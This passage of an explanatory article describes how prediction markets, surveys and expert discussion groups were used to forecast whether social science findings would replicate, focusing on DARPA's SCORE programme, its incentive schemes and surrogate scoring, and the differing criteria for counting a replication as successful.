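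Some of the traders' apparent mistakes may have come from replications that missed real effects. The psychology and economics projects planned their samples to have about a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. But published effects tend to be exaggerated, and in the economics replications the average effect was only 66% of the original. If the true effect is half the published size, a replication planned this way has about a 37% chance of detecting it, so a trader who rightly believed in the effect would usually lose her bet. Camerer and colleagues used roughly four times as many participants in their second stage for this reason, and market prices were most accurate in their project, with 18 of 21 correct. With so few studies, though, that could be luck, or the findings may have been easier to judge.

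For the same reason, a price can differ from the probability that a hypothesis is true. If a hypothesis has a 60% chance of being true, and the replication has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 2.5% chance of a false positive in the right direction, the chance of a successful replication is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.025, or 55%. Working backwards from the prices, Dreber and colleagues estimated that the typical hypothesis in their sample had a 9% chance of being true before anyone tested it and 56% after the original study. A successful replication then raised the figure to 98%, and a failed one lowered it to 6%. These estimates are probably too precise, because they assume that the traders' prices were accurate and that the replications were as sensitive as planned.

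### What the market adds to a survey

The survey taken before the markets opened predicted the outcomes almost as well as the markets did. Predicting success whenever the average survey answer was above 50% gave 68 correct predictions, seven fewer than the markets, and the difference was not statistically significant. The survey averages also had almost the same correlation with the outcomes, 0.564 compared with 0.581 for the markets.

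Gordon and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the markets in a second measure, the average gap between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. The gap was 0.384 for the markets and 0.423 for the surveys. But this measure favours forecasts close to 0 or 1, even when they are overconfident. If a finding has a 70% chance of replicating, a forecast of 0.70 has an expected gap of 0.42, while a forecast of 1.00 has one of 0.30. Market prices were generally further from 50% than survey averages, so they would score better on this measure even if the traders knew nothing that justified the more extreme prices.

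Researchers can also get more extreme forecasts from a survey without running a market. Gordon and colleagues counted the share of respondents who thought a finding more likely than not to replicate, instead of averaging their probabilities. This reduced the gap to 0.39, which removed most of the markets' advantage over the survey.

The trading record also suggests that traders had most of their knowledge before trading began. Of the eventual reduction in error, 65% came within the first hour of a market's opening and 90% within the first week. After that, prices kept moving without becoming reliably more accurate. If traders had been learning a lot from one another's bets, the improvement would probably have taken longer.

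The comparison between the survey and the market isn't a fair one, because the same people took part in both and always did the survey first. Filling it in made them think about every study before they traded, which may have helped the market. Knowing they would soon be betting may also have made them more careful with the survey. To separate the effects of the two methods, researchers would have to assign people at random to the survey or the market, or at least vary the order.

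### Twenty-eight classic experiments

A later test, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), gave weaker results. Its markets covered well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making, and half of the original papers had been cited more than about 1,000 times. Students at the University of Hong Kong repeated the experiments online as part of their coursework or theses. Other early-career researchers joined later to check and write up about half of the replications.

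There were two rounds, one with 64 traders in December 2019 and one with 50 in September 2020. Each trader received $50 to bet with and could keep only the proceeds from money they bet, so they gained nothing by holding it back. Sixteen of the 28 findings replicated (57%), while the average price was 70%, so these traders were also too optimistic.

The market and the survey were each right about 18 of the 28 outcomes, only two more than if they had predicted success every time. The correlation with outcomes was 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for the survey. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the survey's is compatible with no relationship. The correlation for prices was 0.08 in the first round, which had 12 studies, and 0.56 in the second, which had 16, but with so few studies a difference of that size could easily be chance. Chandrashekar and colleagues also advise caution because they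 had not registered their analysis plan in advance.

Their results also bear on the boldness problem. The market's average gap was again smaller than the survey's, 0.40 against 0.46. When they squared the gaps, which removes the reward for exaggerating, the market's advantage nearly disappeared (0.22 against 0.24). They doubt that the small gain in accuracy justifies the extra cost of a market, and they conclude that running a replication is far more informative than predicting one.

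Across these 28 experiments and the earlier 103, markets predicted 93 of 131 results correctly (71%) and surveys predicted 86 (66%). Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, asked people to forecast results from another DARPA social science programme, but neither the market prices nor the survey answers predicted them well. Only 39 people traded.

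### Why the bets could be settled

Whatever their accuracy, these projects worked well as markets. People traded actively, and nearly all the bets had a clear result within months. Dreber and colleagues paid traders about five months after each set of markets closed, using the final market price for the three studies whose replications were late. A trader who bet against a finding could therefore expect to be paid for being right, not just for guessing what other traders would think.

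The organizers also fixed the rules before trading began. In the economics project and the *Nature* and *Science* project, each replication team wrote a report setting out its hypothesis, sample and analysis, sent it to the original authors for comment, and published it before collecting data, so traders knew what result would count as a success. Fixing the rule in advance mattered because the number of successes depended on it. Eleven of the 18 economics findings replicated by the chosen rule, but 14 would have counted if the replicators had pooled the old and new data.

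Simple rules also seem to have helped. The Many Labs 2 market organizers also let people bet on the size of each effect, but those markets attracted little trading. In eight of the 28 classic experiments, success depended on how many of several tests came out significant, which Chandrashekar and colleagues think may have made forecasting harder.

A replicator could cheat by betting on failure and running a careless experiment, or could hear about the odds and unconsciously look for the expected result. Dreber and colleagues barred participants from betting on studies they were helping to replicate. When the first markets closed, replicators already knew eight of the results, but they had agreed to keep them secret. In the economics project, only three team members could see the prices, and none of the three collected data.

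The fixed rule that settles the bets doesn't always settle the scientific argument. One of the *Science* papers claimed that handwashing reduces people's need to justify a choice they have just made. In the original study, participants ranked ten music albums, then ranked them again later from a list in a different order. The replicators forgot to change the order. When they found no effect, the original authors, Lee and Schwarz, argued that participants might have remembered their first ranking. Camerer and colleagues thought this unlikely but conceded they couldn't rule it out. Under the rule, the replication still counted as a failure, and anyone who had bet on failure won. In another case, the original authors reran all five of their studies after seeing the replication, and the one that had failed for the replicators failed for them too.

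Replication projects can save money by using market prices to decide which studies to repeat, as one project did in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. Of the 12 findings that ranked highest in the market, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the 12 that ranked lowest. Dreber and colleagues also suggested opening markets on many studies and then repeating a random few. Traders would not know which bets would count, so they would have a reason to take all of them seriously. According to *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021), SCORE wanted forecasts for 3,000 claims. Nobody was going to test most of them, so SCORE needed a similar approach.

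## Forecasting thousands of research claims for SCORE

SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) began in February 2019. The US Department of Defense uses social science to design plans, guide investments and model how societies behave, and it was losing confidence in the research it relied on. DARPA wanted a confidence score for each of about 3,000 published claims, an estimate of how likely the claim was to hold up in a new study. Social Science Space's *DARPA Aims to Score Social and Behavioral Research* (2019) quotes the call for proposals, which asked for tools that could explain their scores and were at least as reliable as the best human assessments.

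An overview of SCORE, reprinted in Gordon's thesis, uses made-up figures to explain the programme's appeal. Suppose a year of new studies can assess a claim with 95% accuracy, a month of reanalysing the old data gives 85%, and a few hours with a group of experts gives 80%. If software could match the experts' accuracy in minutes, funders could reserve the slow methods for claims that are both important and doubtful.

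### Who did what

The Center for Open Science collected about 30,000 papers that 62 journals published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics and psychology to criminology and public administration. It drew a random sample of 3,000 and extracted one claim from each by tracing a finding in the abstract to a hypothesis or statement in the main text, and then to a particular statistical result. This narrowed a broad statement such as "handwriting helps memory" to one test on one group of people, which is specific enough to bet on.

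The Center did not look for each paper's most important claim, because a trial run had shown that this was too hard to define. A confidence score therefore may not apply to the claim that matters most. The pseudonymous trader Alvaro de Menard complained in *What's Wrong with Social Science and How to Fix It* (2020) that the chosen claim was sometimes uncontroversial while the paper's central experiment was highly questionable. In such cases, a high score for the claim is little reason to trust the paper. In the second half of the programme, the Center extracted as many claims as it could from each of 200 papers.

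Two teams collected human forecasts and competed to produce the most accurate scores. Replication Markets, led by the contractor KeyW (later part of Jacobs), used surveys and prediction markets. The repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne used small discussion groups.

Three more teams built algorithms. Pennsylvania State University trained trading bots on the results of past replications and let them bet against one another. The company Two Six Technologies wrote software that extracted details such as sample sizes and statistical tests from a paper's text. The University of Southern California combined similar details with information about the paper's wider scientific context.

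A separate evaluation group graded the human forecasts against the results of the Center's replications. It graded the algorithms mainly on how well they predicted the human scores for all 3,000 claims, presumably because there would be too few replications to grade them another way. An algorithm could therefore earn a good grade by reproducing the human forecasters' mistakes. None of the five teams could learn which claims the Center had chosen to test until they had submitted their scores. By the Center for Open Science's count, 865 researchers took part in SCORE.

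### Bets that nobody would settle

In the earlier markets, replicators tested nearly every finding that people had bet on. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) reports that SCORE could test only about 5% of its claims. A forecaster who studied a claim carefully would therefore usually never learn whether she had been right.

The simplest solution is to refund every bet on an untested claim. The trader in the earlier example thinks a finding has a 70% chance of failing and spends $51.1 to bring its price down from 0.50 to 0.30. In an ordinary market her expected gain is $8.2. If bets on 95% of claims are refunded, her expected gain falls to 0.05 × $8.2, or about $0.4. Moving the price to 0.30 is still her best choice, so refunds don't encourage her to lie. But 40 cents is very little pay for reading a paper, especially if the organizers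 hold her money for a year or more.

Refunds also make it valuable to guess which claims the replicators will test. If a claim is certain to be tested, the same trade is worth the full $8.2, or 20 times as much. A trader with a good guess would study the likely claims and ignore the rest, although DARPA wanted a score for every one. Traders in SCORE had some basis for guessing. The Center chose its candidates at random but did not expect to complete a study of every one, and an online experiment is much easier to repeat than a survey that followed families for ten years.

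### Decision markets

*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes decision markets as a way to restore the lost incentive. A decision market combines a set of prediction markets with a rule that gives each claim some probability of being tested. If the replicators test a claim, the organizers divide the payoffs in its market by that probability. Markets on untested claims pay nothing.

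With a 5% chance of a test, a winning share pays $20 instead of $1. The trader's $51.1 bought her 84.7 "no" shares, which will pay $1,694 if the replicators test the claim and it fails. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.7, or 3.5%, so her expected payout is $59.3. Subtracting her stake leaves an expected gain of $8.2, the same as in an ordinary market. But she will lose the whole stake 96.5% of the time, so few people would want to make this bet with their own money.

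Adjusting the payoffs has a second use. Liu and colleagues hoped that forecasts would eventually help decide which studies to repeat, so that scarce replication money went where it was most useful. But if prices determine which claims are tested, traders may have a reason to hide what they know. Suppose the organizers will test only the claims with the lowest prices, and a trader believes that a claim priced at 0.20 has a 90% chance of replicating. If she buys "yes" shares, the price rises, the claim drops off the list and her shares never pay. So she has no reason to correct the price, and the organizers test a sound claim because they think it is doubtful.

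Now suppose that a higher price only reduces the claim's chance of being tested, say from 10% to 2%. The payoff on a winning share rises from $10 to $50, so each "yes" share is still worth 90 cents to her, and she can trade on what she believes. This works only if every claim has some chance of being tested, because no payoff can make up for a zero chance. The organizers therefore have to spend some of their budget on claims they would have skipped based on the prices.

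The decision market on online experiments, in which 162 social scientists traded, met this condition. The Center for Open Science's *decision markets predict replicability of online experiments* reports that the organizers repeated the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random. Without the two random picks, a trader who moved a study's price towards the middle would have had no chance of being paid.

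In SCORE, prices did not affect which claims were chosen for replication. Replication Markets used the simplest kind of decision market, in which every claim was supposed to have the same chance of being chosen.

### Scoring a forecast without the outcome

Even a well-designed decision market can't reward forecasters until the replications are done. Replication Markets wanted to reward its survey forecasters every month, before any outcomes existed, so it used surrogate scoring. This method grades a forecast against a stand-in for the outcome made from other people's forecasts.

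The stand-in is often wrong, and scoring forecasts directly against it would penalize people for disagreeing with it. Suppose it is wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the finding would replicate. Someone who believes a finding has a 30% chance of replicating should then expect the stand-in to be "yes" with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. She would get the best expected score by reporting 38% instead of the 30% she believes.

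Surrogate scoring removes this distortion by correcting for the error rates. In Liu and colleagues' formula, p is the forecast and s is the stand-in, which is 1 for a successful replication and 0 for a failed one:

SSR(p, s) = [(1 − e₁₋ₛ) · S(p, s) − eₛ · S(p, 1 − s)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

S is the ordinary score, here the Brier loss (p − s)², so lower is better. The error rate e₀ is the chance that the stand-in is 1 when the true outcome is 0, and e₁ is the chance that it is 0 when the true outcome is 1.

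Take a forecast of 0.3 and error rates of 0.2. The ordinary Brier loss is 0.09 if the finding fails to replicate and 0.49 if it succeeds. The corrected losses are:

- **Stand-in 0:** (0.8 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49) / 0.6 = −0.043
- **Stand-in 1:** (0.8 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.09) / 0.6 = 0.623

If the claim is false, the stand-in is 0 in 80% of cases and 1 in the other 20%. The average corrected loss is then 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09, the same loss she would have received from the true outcome. If the claim is true, the same calculation gives 0.49. A single corrected loss can be far from the true loss, and even negative, but the errors average out over many claims. Since her average loss matches the one she would get from true outcomes, she does best by reporting what she believes.

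To make the stand-in, the team's software averaged the forecasts for a claim and used that average as the probability that the stand-in would be "yes". The software then estimated the error rates from the pattern of everyone's forecasts across all the claims. Each person's score was an average over both possible stand-ins, so no prize depended on a random draw.

The method's weak point is its estimate of the error rates. It can allow for scattered mistakes but has trouble with mistakes that everyone shares, because from the forecasts alone a shared mistake looks like agreement on the truth. If a type of false claim fools most forecasters, the stand-in might be wrong about those claims 60% of the time while the software's estimate is 20%. A forecast of 0.3 would then have an average corrected loss of 0.357, while a forecast of 0.7 would have a loss of only 0.223, even though 0.3 is closer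 to the truth.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on predictions of artwork prices, where the outcomes were known. For SCORE, they could compare the survey forecasts only with prediction market prices, and found a strong correlation. This correlation is weak support for the method, since many of the same people took part in both the surveys and the markets.

An opening round gave another reason for caution, because the choice of scoring rule affected who counted as the best forecasters. In August 2019, before anyone forecast individual claims, participants predicted the replication rate for SCORE as a whole and for each field and period. The overall forecast was 47% from the market and 49% from a simple average of the survey answers. The team then averaged only the people with the best surrogate scores, which gave 31% when those scores were based on the Brier loss and 49% when they were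 based on a rank-based alternative.

The team switched to the rank-based version for its prizes before the first regular round, citing new theoretical results. The change also suited DARPA's main test, which rewarded a team for giving higher scores to findings that replicated than to those that didn't. Forecasts can do well on this test even if they are all 20 points too low.

### Replication Markets month by month

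The team recruited through the same channels as the earlier projects, and anyone interested could join. The notice *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019) also welcomed readers' students. By the time the opening survey began, 478 people had signed up, and 226 of them completed the survey. About 80% worked in academia, but only 7.5% were senior academics such as full professors. More than half were interested in psychology and 44% in economics, while political science, education and sociology each attracted only about a tenth. The 3,000 claims were spread much more widely across fields than the forecasters' interests were.

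Regular rounds began in September 2019, each with about 300 claims. In the first week of each round, participants answered surveys in batches of ten claims, usually from one journal. For each claim, they gave the probability that a high-powered replication would find a significant effect in the same direction. They also estimated how many other participants would put that probability above 50% and rated how plausible the claim was in itself. Markets on the same claims then opened for two weeks.

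Gordon gives the prizes for the regular rounds.

| Task | Prize money | Who received it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $160 for each batch of ten claims | Top four by surrogate score: $80, $40, $20 and $20 | After that month's markets closed |
| Market, rounds 1–5 | About $9,000 a round | Traders, in proportion to points earned | After the replications |
| Market, round 6 | $750 for each claim tested | Traders, in proportion to points earned | After the replications |

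Traders bet with points, not money. Each received 300 points a round, plus a bonus of up to 30% for regular participation, and lost any points left uninvested when the market closed. Traders got nothing back for shares in untested claims. With real money, this rule would discourage people from trading, since the organizers did not multiply the payoffs on tested claims to compensate. But the points were worthless outside the market, so traders only had to decide which claims to invest them in. If all claims are equally likely to be tested, multiplying every payoff by 20 would make no difference, because the prize money is divided according to each trader's share of the points.

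The number of points was more of a limitation. As in the earlier projects, an automated market maker set the prices, and under its settings halving any price took 100 points. A trader who thought many claims were overpriced could therefore halve the prices of only three of the 300. By early 2020, Liu and colleagues had more than 1,500 eligible participants, but only about 150 were active. Together those 150 had around 45,000 points a round, or 150 for each claim, so one group of traders had little room to correct another.

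The team set each market's opening price from the p-value in the original paper. The price was 0.80 if p was 0.001 or less, 0.40 if p was between 0.001 and 0.01, and 0.30 if p was higher. Charles Twardy, a member of the team, wrote on his blog, ctwardy, that this rule had been 60–70% accurate in the past. A fair test of the traders therefore measures how much they improved on the opening prices.

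Twardy also told traders to consider the usual replication rate in the field and how a price had reached its current level. If one person had moved it wildly, reversing part of the move could be profitable. He gave the example of a participant in SciCast, an earlier forecasting project, who had made much of his money with a bot that half-reversed wild trades by new accounts. This strategy can make prices more accurate, but it lets traders earn money without reading any papers.

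### Waiting for the money

Dreber and colleagues had paid their traders within months, but Replication Markets could not, because the COVID-19 pandemic delayed the replications. When Gordon submitted his thesis in 2021, SCORE had scheduled the replications to finish in 2022, more than two years after the first regular markets closed.

The payout rules also changed. In rounds 1 to 5, a share could pay only if the replicators collected new data for the claim. From February 2020, SCORE also counted tests on existing data that the original authors had not used, such as the same economic indicator for later years. The team extended its contracts to cover these tests from round 6 and expected about 125 claims to settle. This made a payout more likely, but not for people who had bet in the first five rounds.

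Monthly survey prizes were meant to keep people interested during the wait. Liu and colleagues saw participation rise after the first awards, and some winners announced their awards on Twitter or their personal websites. But the team had no comparison group without prizes, and only about one in ten eligible participants was active.

De Menard put the total prize money at about $200,000. The amounts Gordon lists come to about $192,000 if the 125 claims are the total for the last five rounds and each paid $750. Either total is less than $70 for each of the 3,000 claims, not counting the cost of the replications.

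### An outsider at the top of the rankings

De Menard wrote the fullest account by a participant. Social Science Space, which reprinted part of his post as *Excerpt from ‘What’s Wrong with Social Science and How to Fix It’* (2020), noted that he was not an academic. He skimmed 2,578 papers in a year, spending about two and a half minutes on each, or roughly 107 hours in all. He reported finishing first in three of the ten survey rounds and six of the ten market rounds.

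Those results suggest that a few regular participants won much of the money. The survey rules let one person enter many batches, and someone who came first in all 30 batches of a round would collect $2,400, half of that month's survey prizes. But the rankings don't show how much anyone earned, and first place in a market round was provisional because the replications were unfinished.

De Menard thought predicting replication was easy because the problems in weak papers were obvious without close study of the statistics. His example of a typical bad paper had 23 participants and a complicated three-variable interaction that barely reached significance. He thought that if an amateur could spot such papers, the experts who published and cited them had no excuse.

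He wrote this before any results were available, so his main evidence of his skill was his ranking. In the surveys, rankings depended on surrogate scores, which are based on other participants' forecasts. He may well have been a good forecaster, but a high ranking is weaker evidence than he suggested when the forecasts haven't been checked against outcomes.

De Menard's summary of the market prices is more informative. In the opening round, participants expected replication rates to rise steadily, from 43% for papers published in 2009 and 2010 to 55% for 2017 and 2018. After they had seen the papers, their average forecasts barely rose with publication year, from 53.4% for 2009 to 55.8% for 2018. They had also expected education to be one of the two weakest fields, but after a quick reading of the claims they rated it almost as highly as economics. De Menard attributed this partly to education's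 large randomized trials.

### Small groups instead of a market

The repliCATS project (Collaborative Assessments for Trustworthy Science) addressed the same basic question but had participants discuss their answers. It used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each group of four to six people received a paper and one claim from it. Each person first read the paper alone, estimated whether the claim would replicate and wrote down their reasons. Then they saw the others' estimates and reasons, and discussed them in person or through online comments.

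After the discussion, everyone made a second estimate in private. The group didn't have to agree, because the project combined the second estimates mathematically. Some formulas took a simple average, while others gave more weight to people who had offered a wider range of reasons or had been willing to change their minds. Having people estimate alone before and after the discussion makes it harder for a confident speaker to impose a view, but a persuasive, mistaken argument can still spread through the group.

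Participants in a Replication Markets survey had little reason to mention that a paper had used the wrong statistical test, because the comment box was optional and prizes depended only on the probabilities they gave. In repliCATS, the other members of the group could check such an objection before making their second estimates, and the project kept the written reasons. Those reasons are more useful than a market price of 0.30 to someone deciding whether to trust a paper.

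repliCATS's *SCORE program renewed for phase 2* reports that more than 550 people had taken part by the end of the first phase. If one group assessed each of the 3,000 claims, participants made 12,000 to 18,000 assessments, or roughly 22 to 33 per person. Each assessment involved reading, discussion and two estimates, which takes longer than the two and a half minutes de Menard spent on a paper.

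The announcement invites participants to join workshops and earn badges, but mentions no prize money. It also presents the procedure as training in peer review, because participants can compare their judgements with those of others in the group. These rewards don't depend on replication results, so repliCATS didn't need surrogate scores or inflated payoffs to keep participants honest. But participants had no financial reason to work harder on a difficult claim, so repliCATS had to rely on their interest in the work and on colleagues reading their reasons.

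## How SCORE decided whether a finding had replicated

SCORE's forecasters had given probabilities for thousands of claims, and the Center for Open Science organized new studies to test these forecasts. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports new tests of 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. All 274 were positive results, meaning the original authors had claimed to find an effect, usually because the p-value was below 0.05.

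### From 3,900 papers to 164

By the end of the programme, the Center had enlarged its sample from 3,000 papers to 3,900. It drew them at random, balanced across journals and years, and made 1,500 eligible for replication. After that the selection was no longer random, because a paper went forward only if a team with the right skills wanted it and could afford to do the study. Teams started on 198 papers and finished 164, or 11% of those eligible. Psychology supplied about a quarter of the eligible papers but more than a third of the finished ones. Findings from expensive research might replicate at a different rate from findings from cheap research, so the results may not hold for all 1,500.

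The teams came from 31 countries, and anyone could apply to join. The Center for Open Science's *The SCORE Project* (2019), a call for collaborators, offered them training, co-authorship of the final papers, and a grant to conduct the research. It tied none of these rewards to the result, so replicators had no financial reason to hope for a failed replication, unlike ERROR reviewers, who earn more for finding a serious fault.

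Teams collected new data for 98 of the papers and, for the other 66, found existing data that the original authors had not used. Each team first wrote a design and an analysis plan. An independent editor sent these to reviewers, including at least one of the original authors if any agreed, and the team then registered the plan publicly.

SCORE asked teams for a "good faith" test of the claim, which could mean changing the original procedure. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it years later could use Obama again, the current US president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about, which the team and its reviewers had to decide before anyone saw the new data.

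### About half succeeded

SCORE's main criterion was a significant effect with the same pattern as the original, which is also what Replication Markets had asked its forecasters about. By this criterion, 80.8 of the 164 papers replicated, or 49.3%. The count is fractional because some papers had several claims tested, and each claim in a paper with three tested claims counted as a third of a paper. If every claim counts equally, 151 of 274 replicated, or 55.1%.

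Most of the other replications found no significant effect, but in 9.7% of papers the new study found a significant effect that contradicted the original pattern. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education. The sample included only 13 education papers, though, and differences this large between fields could easily be due to chance. Tim Parker, a biologist who was not involved in the project, told The New York Times (2026) that the overall rate was in line with earlier, smaller studies.

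The replications were large enough that the median one had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original, if that effect existed. This chance is called statistical power, and 86% of the replications had at least 75% power.

The effects also shrank. Where Tyner and colleagues could convert the results to correlations, the median fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in another. That share fell by 82%, from about 6% to about 1%. So a policy based on the original number could achieve less than expected even where the effect is real.

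### Thirteen ways to count

No definition of a successful replication is generally accepted, so Tyner and colleagues applied twelve more criteria to the same studies. Success rates across all thirteen criteria ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, and the main criterion gave the median rate, 49.3%.

The imaginary handwriting study, with its 200 students and 10-point gap, shows how this can happen. Suppose the standard error, a measure of how much a result like this varies by chance, was 4 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, then runs from 2.2 to 17.8 points.

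Two teams now repeat the study, one with 500 students and one with 2,000. Both find that handwriting helps by 3 points. The smaller study's interval runs from −2.0 to 8.0, and the larger study's from 0.5 to 5.5. Here is how the two replications do under five of the thirteen criteria.

- **Significance:** the new effect must be significant and in the original direction. The smaller study's interval includes zero, so it fails. The larger one passes.
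- **Original result in the replication's interval:** the original 10 points must lie inside the new interval. Both studies fail.
- **Replication result in the original's interval:** the new result must lie between 2.2 and 17.8 points. Both studies pass, because the original was so imprecise that even 3 points fits.
- **Meta-analysis:** the old and new results are averaged, with more weight on the more precise one, and the average must be significant. It is 5.0 points with the smaller study and 3.6 with the larger, and both pass.
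- **Small telescopes:** a statistician works out the effect that the original study would have had only a 33% chance of detecting, which here is 6.1 points. A replication fails if its data rule out an effect that large. The smaller study can't rule it out, so it passes. The larger one can, so it fails.

| Criterion | 500 students | 2,000 students | SCORE papers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | Fail | Pass | 49% |
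| Original result in replication's interval | Fail | Fail | 29% |
| Replication result in original's interval | Pass | Pass | 39% |
| Meta-analysis | Pass | Pass | 75% |
| Small telescopes | Pass | Fail | 69% |

Both teams found the same 3-point benefit, yet they get opposite verdicts on both the significance test and the small-telescopes test. The larger study gives good evidence that handwriting helps a little and that the original study was too small to detect such a small benefit reliably. This suggests that luck contributed a lot to the original 10-point result.

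The meta-analysis rate is high because the evidence includes the original result, and every original result was positive. Tyner and colleagues think such a measure may be useful only when it is safe to assume that nobody selected or published results because they were positive, which is a strong assumption for these journals.

Some of the spread between criteria arises because they covered different sets of papers. Only the significance test could be applied to all 164, because the others needed statistics that some studies lacked. The correspondence test covered just 108, partly because Tyner and colleagues left out cases where its result was unclear.

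Another of the thirteen was the opinion of the replication team or the project's coordinators, who had no set rules. Their opinions agreed almost perfectly with the significance test (a correlation of 0.98).

### What this means for a bet

Someone who bet against every paper would have won 25% of their bets under the meta-analysis criterion and 71% under the strictest one. If the organizers could choose the criterion after seeing the data, they could often choose who won, so they have to set it before anyone bets.

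Even with a fixed criterion, the size of the study can decide who gets paid. Under the significance rule, a trader who bet against the handwriting finding wins if the team recruits 500 students and loses if it recruits 2,000, although the result is 3 points either way. Traders in the earlier markets could read the replication plans, but SCORE's forecasters couldn't, because a plan would have revealed which claims the Center was going to test. They were therefore betting partly on a design they hadn't seen, knowing only that the replication would have high power.

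A market also needs a rule for unclear results. Tyner and colleagues could leave an unclear case out of one of their thirteen counts, but a trader who had bet on that case would want either a payout or a refund.

### Why a failure doesn't prove the original wrong

As in the earlier projects, a replication could miss a real effect because the published effect was exaggerated. The power of 99.6% holds only if the original estimate was right. If the true correlation is 0.10, the median in the replications, a standard calculation gives a study with the median sample of 545 participants about a 65% chance of detecting it. Replications that used existing data had a mean power of 87%, compared with 97% for those with new data, because a team can't recruit more people into an old survey.

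A finding about voters could also have been true in 2009 and false ten years later, or true of Americans but not of the people in the new sample. And replicators can make mistakes that neither they nor the reviewers notice.

Finally, SCORE tested only positive results. When several teams study the same modest effect, those who happen to overestimate it are more likely to reach significance, so repeats of their studies will tend to find smaller effects, even if everyone did careful work. The Center's rule of testing only positive claims can account for only some of this bias. When the Center extracted every claim it could from 200 papers, 2,747 of 3,066 (90%) were significant, so the rule left out about a tenth of the published claims. Authors and journals had probably done most of the filtering earlier, by leaving negative results unpublished.

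A successful replication can also mislead. In the study of police killings that ERROR reviewed, the score did not properly adjust for the Black share of the population. A replication that applied the same score to a later year's deaths could well have found the same link with prejudice because of the same flaw. An error-hunter who reads the analysis can catch that kind of flaw, but a market that pays out on replication would then reward people who bet on the flawed finding.

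### Checking the old data

SCORE also ran two studies that needed only the original data, which proved hard to get. For *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) searched articles and online archives and asked authors for the data behind 600 papers. They obtained data for 146 papers, and code as well for 122 of those. For 430 papers (72%), they obtained neither data nor code. Data were available for 54% of papers in political science, 39% in economics and 3% in education.

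Analysts then tried to reproduce the published numbers. For some papers whose authors had supplied nothing, they tried to rebuild the data set from public sources such as a census. A result was precisely reproduced if every statistic matched, and approximately reproduced if the statistics came within 15% of the published ones and any p-value within 0.05. This margin is generous, since a result could lose its statistical significance, with a p-value moving from 0.04 to 0.07, and still count as approximately reproduced.

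The Center for Open Science announced on publication that analysts had reproduced 74% of 143 papers at least approximately and 54% precisely. The accepted manuscript has 145 papers and slightly lower rates. The announced rates were 91% and 77% when analysts had the authors' data and code, and 38% and 11% when they had to rebuild the data.

These percentages leave out the papers that nobody could check. Analysts confirmed the exact numbers in about 77 of the original 600 papers, or 13%. Most of the rest may be accurate. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* points out that a reproduction may fail because the analyst made a mistake or because the method was described vaguely. An error bounty that paid for every mismatch would therefore sometimes pay for the checker's own mistake.

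Access has improved since then. WesternU reports that the share of these journals requiring authors to share data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025. But a checker who has the data still may not be able to trace a result back to its source. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes checks of 64 articles that this leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. The teams fully reproduced 58% of the articles from the authors' final data sets but only 28% from the raw data, because they then also had to repeat the cleaning, the exclusions and the construction of each variable. The Reinhart and Rogoff dispute over missing years was about a decision made at that stage.

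In the other study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 studies, using the original data and whatever method they thought best. Other researchers assessed whether those methods were statistically appropriate. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original to within 0.05 standard deviations, and 57% did to within 0.2. But 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

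So about one competent reanalysis in four disagreed with the published conclusion. This complicates a scheme that pays for disputed choices, because a checker who tries several methods has a good chance of finding one that gives a different answer. If disagreements were independent and equally likely in every study, 78% of studies would have at least one dissenter among five analysts. The true share is probably lower, since disagreements are likely to cluster in the weaker studies. Still, one contrary reanalysis is weak evidence of an error, and a bounty scheme would need to require either a reason why the original method was wrong or agreement among several analysts who had not chosen their methods to get a particular result.

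The Center for Open Science reports that SCORE's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, so any one of them would be a poor substitute for the rest.

### The cost and the wait

In February 2019, the Center for Open Science's *Can machines determine the credibility of research claims?* announced a three-year agreement with DARPA worth up to about $7.6 million. HigherGov, a database of US government awards, lists the final amount as $6,758,088, more than double the initial commitment, and the end date as March 2023. The whole programme must have cost more, because this was one of two DARPA agreements behind the replication study and SCORE also involved five forecasting and algorithm teams.

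The $6.8 million comes to about $41,000 for each of the 164 replicated papers, roughly ten times the most that ERROR would pay out on one paper. This figure indicates the scale of the spending rather than the price of a replication, because the money also paid for other work, such as building the database of claims, and the $6.8 million doesn't include the second agreement.

The call for collaborators scheduled the replications and reanalyses for April 2019 to April 2020, with the first phase to be complete that June. In February 2022 the Center was still recruiting paid analysts to run replications on existing data, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *SCORE replications final call* (2022). That May, Errington and Tyner wrote in *Next Steps for the SCORE Project* (2022) that the project was in its final phase and that they would draft reports over the next six months. Nature received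 the replication paper in March 2025, accepted it in December and published it on 1 April 2026, seven years after the programme began. The oldest papers in the sample were 17 years old by then.

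## How accurate the human and machine forecasts were

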